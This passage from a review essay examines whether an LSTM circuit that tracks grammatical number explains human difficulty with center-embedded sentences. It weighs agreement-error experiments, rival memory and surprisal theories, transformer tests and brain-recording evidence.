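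The circuit supports the reviewer's point, because the syntax unit, which tracks a subject until its verb, does part of what a parser does. The researchers discovered this unit rather than designing it, which is an advantage, but their explanation of the limit depends on it as much as Lewis and Vasishth's explanation depends on their parser. It also depends on the researchers' choice of a gated network (an LSTM) and of the text they trained it on.

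The table overstates how much the rival theories assume. It lists a probabilistic grammar as part of expectation-based theories, but surprisal requires only the probability of the next word. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) explains why programs that process only strings of words can provide that probability. The LSTM is such a program, so it can be used to calculate surprisal. Retrieval theory does assume a grammar and a parser, but Lewis and Vasishth took its memory limits from research outside language and adjusted only one parameter to fit reading times. The reviewer also saw nothing wrong with assuming a way of parsing, since different ways put different loads on memory and the right explanation may well depend on which one people use.

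### Theories that join memory and expectation

Later work has blurred the line between these families of theories. In 2020, Futrell, Gibson and Levy, in *Lossy-Context Surprisal*, proposed that readers predict each word from an imperfect memory of the sentence so far. A reader with the memory m has to consider every context c that could have left it:

p(word | m) = sum over all c of p(c | m) × p(word | c)

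Difficulty is a word's average surprisal given the reader's imperfect memory of the sentence so far. If the sentence began with an unusual structure, the reader is likely to reconstruct a more common one and expect the wrong continuation. The verbs at the end of a doubly center-embedded sentence can therefore be surprising, which corrects the main fault of plain surprisal.

The theory also allows for differences between languages. English readers often fail to notice that the middle verb is missing, while several studies found no such effect in German. Futrell and colleagues reproduced this contrast in a toy grammar by keeping memory the same for both languages and changing only the proportion of relative clauses that end in a verb, from 20% for English to 100% for German. *The language faculty that wasn't* argues more generally that a fixed biological limit on memory cannot explain why speakers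 of different languages cope differently with nesting. The circuit account has an advantage over the Dependency Locality Theory here, because a network's limit depends partly on its training text.

Futrell and colleagues regard a recurrent network as a special case of their theory, in which the activity of the units is the imperfect memory. On this view, the LSTM is one way to implement expectation-based theories rather than a rival to them, and the account of its circuit describes what its memory retains about grammatical number.

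Hahn and colleagues turned the idea into a model that works on ordinary English. They trained it on Wikipedia to keep about half of the last 20 words, choosing the ones that make the next word most predictable. It tends to keep recent and rare words, and uses GPT-2 to fill in the missing ones. In the sentence "The report that the doctor who the diplomat mistrusted cured the patient was surprising", a reader who forgets "that" may reconstruct the beginning as "the report by the doctor", which makes the last verb unexpected. This mistake is less likely with "the fact", because "that" follows "fact" about 70% of the time but follows "report" only about 0.7% of the time.

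In one experiment, 100 English speakers were on average 166 milliseconds faster at the last verb after "fact" than after "report". In a second, with 200 people, the difference was 105 milliseconds. People were also 96 milliseconds slower when the first noun was a plausible subject for the second-to-last verb, as when a report "annoyed the patient" rather than "cured the patient". Plain surprisal and the Dependency Locality Theory predict neither effect in these sentences, and existing retrieval models produce neither. The circuit does not produce them either, at least by itself, because "fact" and "report" are both singular and it would store the same thing for each. The effects also appear at the verb of the outer dependency, even though the circuit should carry that dependency most reliably.

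Other successors measure what a reader has to hold in memory. Kajikawa and colleagues calculated how much hiding each earlier word would change a language model's predictions for the rest of the sentence, and added up the results. The total was 303 bits for doubly center-embedded sentences and 251 for versions without center-embedding. Like the LSTM account, this method uses no grammar. But a difference of about a fifth explains why people manage one sentence and fail at the other only if the limit of their memory happens to fall between the two.

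*Syntactically-guided Information Maintenance in Sentence Comprehension* (2026) returns to counting elements of structure. It reports that people read more slowly when they are waiting for more words and when more dependencies are incomplete, even after taking surprisal into account. The result for dependencies fits the circuit account better than Bader's ratings do, although slower reading is much less severe than a breakdown.

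All these theories still have to explain where the memory limit comes from. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) warns that lossy-context surprisal explains little if researchers choose whichever model of memory fits the reading times. Lakretz and colleagues hoped that training a network to predict words would produce the limit. Hahn and colleagues doubt that training generally does so, because GPT-2 did not show human-like memory limits until they added forgetting. The 2026 paper describes an intermediate approach, a recurrent language model from 2023 whose designers gave it a single attention head so that it could retrieve little at a time. The model reproduced some of the interference between similar words that retrieval theory predicts.

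## What the account predicts and how the predictions have fared

Lakretz and colleagues derive five predictions about people from the circuit, two about agreement errors and three about the brain. They already had results relevant to the error predictions when the paper appeared in April 2020.

| Prediction | Evidence in April 2020 |
|---|---|
| People make more agreement errors on embedded verbs than on main verbs | From networks and people |
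| In doubly center-embedded sentences, they make the most errors on the middle verb | From networks, and indirectly from people |
| Long-range and short-range units are in different brain regions | None from the brain |
| Activity in some regions persists from the subject to the verb | None from the brain |
| Those regions drive the long-range units but not the short-range ones | None from the brain |

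### Errors on embedded verbs

The long-range number units hold on to the outer subject's number while other nouns go by. The embedded subject has no such protection. If people have a similar mechanism, they should make more errors on the embedded verb, even though the main verb is always further from its subject. Lakretz and colleagues tested this in their Italian study with four types of sentence, given here in translation:

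| | Short-range embedded dependency | Long-range embedded dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Successive | The son says that the boy loves | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows |
| Nested | The son that the boy observes avoids | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids |

In the successive sentences, one circuit can handle the two dependencies in turn. Only the sentence about the son, the girl and the fathers has two long-range dependencies open at once.

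The best-studied Italian LSTM made almost no errors on the successive sentences. In the nested ones, it made more errors on the embedded verb than on the main verb, especially when the two subjects differed in number. It still did better than chance on the embedded verb when the embedded dependency was short-range, but when the dependency was long-range it did worse than chance, because it usually gave the verb the outer subject's number.

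The researchers then gave the same types of sentence to 61 psychology students in Milan. Each student judged 540 sentences over two sessions, reading them one word at a time, two per second. A third of the sentences were acceptable, a third had a verb in the wrong number, and the rest were fillers. The researchers counted an error whenever a student missed a wrong verb.

The students did make more errors on the embedded verb. A mismatch in number between the two subjects raised their errors more there than on the main verb, both when the embedded dependency was long-range (p = 0.008) and when it was short-range (p = 0.02). This result counts against theories of feature percolation, which explain agreement errors by supposing that an attractor's number spreads upwards through the sentence's structure. The outer subject is higher in the structure than the embedded verb, so its number would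 have to spread downwards. Retrieval theory doesn't have this problem, and its simulations also show more difficulty at embedded verbs, although nobody had used them to predict agreement errors in these sentences.

Lakretz and colleagues also predicted that mismatched subjects would cause more errors when the embedded dependency was long-range. The students made somewhat more errors on long-range dependencies, but the mismatch did not add significantly more errors there than on short-range ones. This result matters more for the theory than the successful prediction does, because only a long-range embedded dependency needs the circuit that is already occupied. The students had trouble with the embedded verb even when the dependency was short-range, so a shortage of long-range units is not the obvious cause. A real difference may have been too small for the experiment to detect.

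The network and the students also differed on the hardest sentences, where the network fell below chance on the embedded verb and the students stayed just above it (p = 0.028). The comparison is rough, because the network chose between two verb forms, while the students had to notice a mistake. A student who accepted every sentence would have missed all the wrong verbs, rather than the half expected by chance.

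The researchers argue that the network had enough practice. Its training text contained about 80 million words, while children hear fewer than 30 million in their first three years. But the students were 23 on average, so they had far more practice than a three-year-old.

The researchers think the network and people may differ only in degree, with the network handling one long-range dependency and failing at two, and people handling two and perhaps failing at three. This fits the students' results but doesn't explain the original puzzle. "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away" has only two long-range dependencies, dog–ran and cat–chased, the same number as the sentence about the son, the girl and the fathers. The third dependency, mouse–bit, is short-range, and in the circuit account the short-range units handle it. A reader who can handle two long-range dependencies should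 therefore get all three verbs right. To explain why readers fail, the account would have to assume that short-range dependencies count toward the limit too.

The prediction also depends on the network. The researchers chose Italian partly because the Italian LSTM handled nested sentences better than the English one. As mentioned earlier, the English LSTM had more trouble with the main verb than with the embedded verb, which is the opposite of the students' pattern. *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models* (2020) reports that LSTMs in several languages, with the exception of German, were only slightly better than chance at agreement across an object relative clause, such as "that the boy observes". Many LSTMs are therefore poor at carrying the subject's number to the main verb, which is what the circuit is supposed to do best.

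### Errors on the middle verb

The account predicts that people do worst on the middle verb of doubly center-embedded sentences. Lakretz and colleagues gathered the evidence from networks by training them on artificial languages. The languages had a handful of noun-like and verb-like words that agreed in number, and filler words that had no number. The researchers could separately control how often another clause was nested inside the sentence and how often a filler word appeared, so they could make dependencies longer without making the nesting deeper, which is hard to do with real text.

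They trained six types of recurrent network and tested them on up to ten nested dependencies. All six could handle longer dependencies than those in their training data. For example, an LSTM trained with gaps of up to 16 filler words could handle gaps of 32 if there was only one dependency. None of the six learned to handle deeper nesting in general. Two had an extra memory that worked as a stack, where the last item in is the first one out. Nested subjects need their verbs in that order, but the stack did not help these networks generalize to greater depths.

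When the nesting was deeper than in training, the LSTMs tended to get the innermost and outermost verbs right and the middle ones wrong. Three of the other five types of network did the same. Lakretz and colleagues compare this to the way people remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle.

The networks showed this pattern only when the nesting was deeper than in their training. The network they analyzed most closely was trained on up to five nested dependencies, and it could handle three, the number in the sentence about the dog, the cat and the mouse. The prediction for people therefore assumes that readers have had too little practice with three. That is plausible because people rarely write such sentences, but it makes experience part of the explanation.

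The same network also failed in a different way. With two dependencies and 12 filler words in each gap, the unit that stored several numbers at once no longer held a clear trace of the first noun's number by the time the outer verb was due. The network lost the outer dependency, which the account predicts should be the safest.

In 1999, Edward Gibson and James Thomas asked English speakers to rate doubly center-embedded sentences with one of the three verbs removed. Removing the first or last verb made the sentences seem more complex, but removing the middle one made no significant difference. Many people, for example, accept "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired met Jack", even though "the nurse" has no verb.

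The syntax unit may explain why people accept a sentence with a missing verb. It tracks only the outer subject, so nothing in the circuit records that "the nurse" still needs a verb. But accepting such a sentence is a different error from giving a verb the wrong number. The direct test would count people's agreement errors at each of the three verbs of a complete sentence, and nobody appears to have done this.

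The effect also varies between languages. Vasishth, Suckow and colleagues (2009), in *Short-term forgetting in sentence comprehension*, measured reading times in seven experiments. Leaving out the middle verb made the sentences easier to read in English but harder in German. Other researchers have found the English pattern in French and Spanish. Frank, Trompenaars and Vasishth (2016), in *Cross-Linguistic Differences in Processing Double-Embedded Relative Clauses*, found no advantage from leaving out the verb for Dutch speakers reading Dutch, but did find one for Dutch and German speakers reading English.

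A fixed limit in the brain cannot easily explain this, because the same people behave differently in their two languages. Frank and colleagues attribute the difference to experience. Readers of Dutch and German learn to expect several verbs in a row because clauses in those languages often end that way, which is rare in English. The researchers also trained a single recurrent network on both Dutch and English, and it reproduced the difference. The network had the same number of units for both languages, so a general shortage of units was not the cause.

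In 2015, Jana Häussler and Markus Bader found that even German readers were faster without the middle verb if the whole structure was part of a larger sentence, as in "I believe that the exciting book that ...". So experience with verbs in final position may raise the limit without removing it. This would fit a version of the circuit account in which training determines how many dependencies a network can keep open, but not a version in which the network can keep open exactly one.

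### Similar failures in other networks

If networks without this circuit fail on the same sentences, the failure alone is weak evidence that people have the circuit. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, tested transformers on two kinds of sentence beginning:

- "The keys that the man holds are"
- "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are"

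With the shorter beginning, the four English GPT-2 models made almost no errors on the embedded verb, "holds". The longer beginning has only three more words, but with it the models' accuracy on that verb fell below chance, as described earlier. They remained above chance on the main verb, although it is further from its subject. This pattern is close to what the circuit account predicts for an LSTM.

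The researchers also tested two versions of RoBERTa, a transformer that fills in missing words. Both versions scored below chance too, whether a singular subject stood between two plural nouns or a plural subject stood between two singular ones. RoBERTa has access to the whole sentence, so it does not have to carry the subject's number forward from word to word. Something other than an occupied memory unit must therefore cause its errors. Perhaps two nouns of one number outweigh one noun of the other, and this could also contribute to the LSTM's errors.

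A later experiment shows that a transformer can make agreement errors without a second long-range dependency. Zacharopoulos, Desbordes and Sablé-Meyer (2023), in *Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement*, used sentences such as "The writer who knows the happy young journalists climbs", where the attractor, "journalists", is right next to the main verb. In other sentences they put "the most" between the attractor and the verb. People and two transformers both did worse when the attractor was next to the verb. The transformers came close to chance, while people were still right most of the time. The results may slightly overstate human accuracy because the researchers excluded anyone who scored below 70% on the main task, though they report consistent results for the full group.

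They suspect that both people and models are sensitive to how likely one word is to follow another. "Journalists climb" is more likely than "journalists climbs", whatever the sentence's subject. They also note that retrieval theory might explain the human results. Under either explanation, the noun nearest the verb causes errors unrelated to keeping two dependencies open.

Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) tested larger models on deeper nesting in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, using 9,720 comprehension questions about sentences with one to six nested clauses. Without their reasoning modes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 answered about 80% correctly at one level of nesting and between 24% and 52% at six. Accuracy declined steadily, whereas a memory that could hold only one item would have produced a sharp drop at the second level. However, these questions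 tested comprehension, not grammatical agreement.

The models also relied on what usually happens in the world. Half the sentences described plausible events and half implausible ones, such as a waiter delivering mail. Plausibility made little difference with one or two nested clauses. From three onwards the models did better on the plausible sentences, and by six the gap was more than nine percentage points. A small pilot with 24 people found no consistent effect of plausibility.

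Reasoning modes improved the models' accuracy, and GPT-5's near-perfect score on double center-embedding shows that transformers don't have to fail at it. But GPT-2's failures resemble the LSTM's even though GPT-2 has no gated units to fill up, so this pattern of failure is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism.

### Predictions about the brain

Behavioral experiments cannot show whether people have such a circuit, so the predictions about the brain matter more. Lakretz and colleagues expect the long-range units to be in higher-level regions of the cortex, perhaps in very small areas, and the short-range units to be in lower-level regions or at both levels. In the networks, the long-range units tended to be in the highest layer, while the short-range units were spread across several layers.

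Some brain-imaging results are related to this division but do not test it. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear* (2025) cites studies in which separate regions respond to hierarchical and linear grammars. Those studies compare kinds of grammar, whereas the prediction concerns two ways of storing the same noun's number.

Regev, Casto and colleagues (2024), in *Neural populations in the language network*, recorded from electrodes inside the skull and found that some groups of neurons respond to a longer stretch of preceding words than others do. These groups were interleaved across the language network, which does not fit a neat division between higher and lower regions. But the researchers were not looking for grammatical number, so the groups may not correspond to the two kinds of unit.

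*Disentangling Hierarchical and Sequential Computations during Sentence Processing* (Zacharopoulos, Dehaene and Lakretz, 2022), co-written by two of the circuit's proponents, comes closer. It used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head, to compare the brain's response to words that violate a sentence's structure with its response to words that are merely unexpected after the previous word. Language models reacted to both kinds of violation, but people showed only effects of structure.

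This finding is hard to reconcile with the account, in which people have a short-range mechanism that follows the latest noun regardless of structure. It also seems to conflict with the experiment on "the happy young journalists", where a noun next to the verb did mislead people. However, magnetoencephalography may have missed a weak response, and the 2022 study is a conference abstract without detailed results. For now, the finding is evidence against a close match between people and networks, but it provides little information about where in the brain the long-range units might be.

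Recordings from inside the skull can locate responses to agreement more precisely. *Multiple dimensions of syntactic structure* (2024) describes experiments in which ten epilepsy patients heard two-word phrases such as "they run" and "they runs". The incorrect phrases increased activity about 300 milliseconds after the verb began, first in the back of the temporal lobe and then in the lower frontal lobe. Because nothing came between the subject and the verb, the experiments show where the brain reacts to an agreement error, but not where it keeps the subject's number during a long-range dependency.

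No published work appears to have tested the other two predictions. One is that certain regions stay active from a subject to its verb, as the syntax unit does. To test it, researchers would have to separate this activity from the general effort of reading a long sentence. Successive and nested sentences like those in the Italian study would help, because the activity should stop at the first verb in "The son says that the boy loves" but continue past it in "The son that the boy observes avoids".

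The other untested prediction is that these syntactic regions control the storage of number across long-range dependencies but not short-range ones. Lakretz and colleagues could read the connections between units directly in the network, but in a person they would first have to find both kinds of number unit, then show that activity in the syntactic regions changes what the long-range units store but not what the short-range units store.
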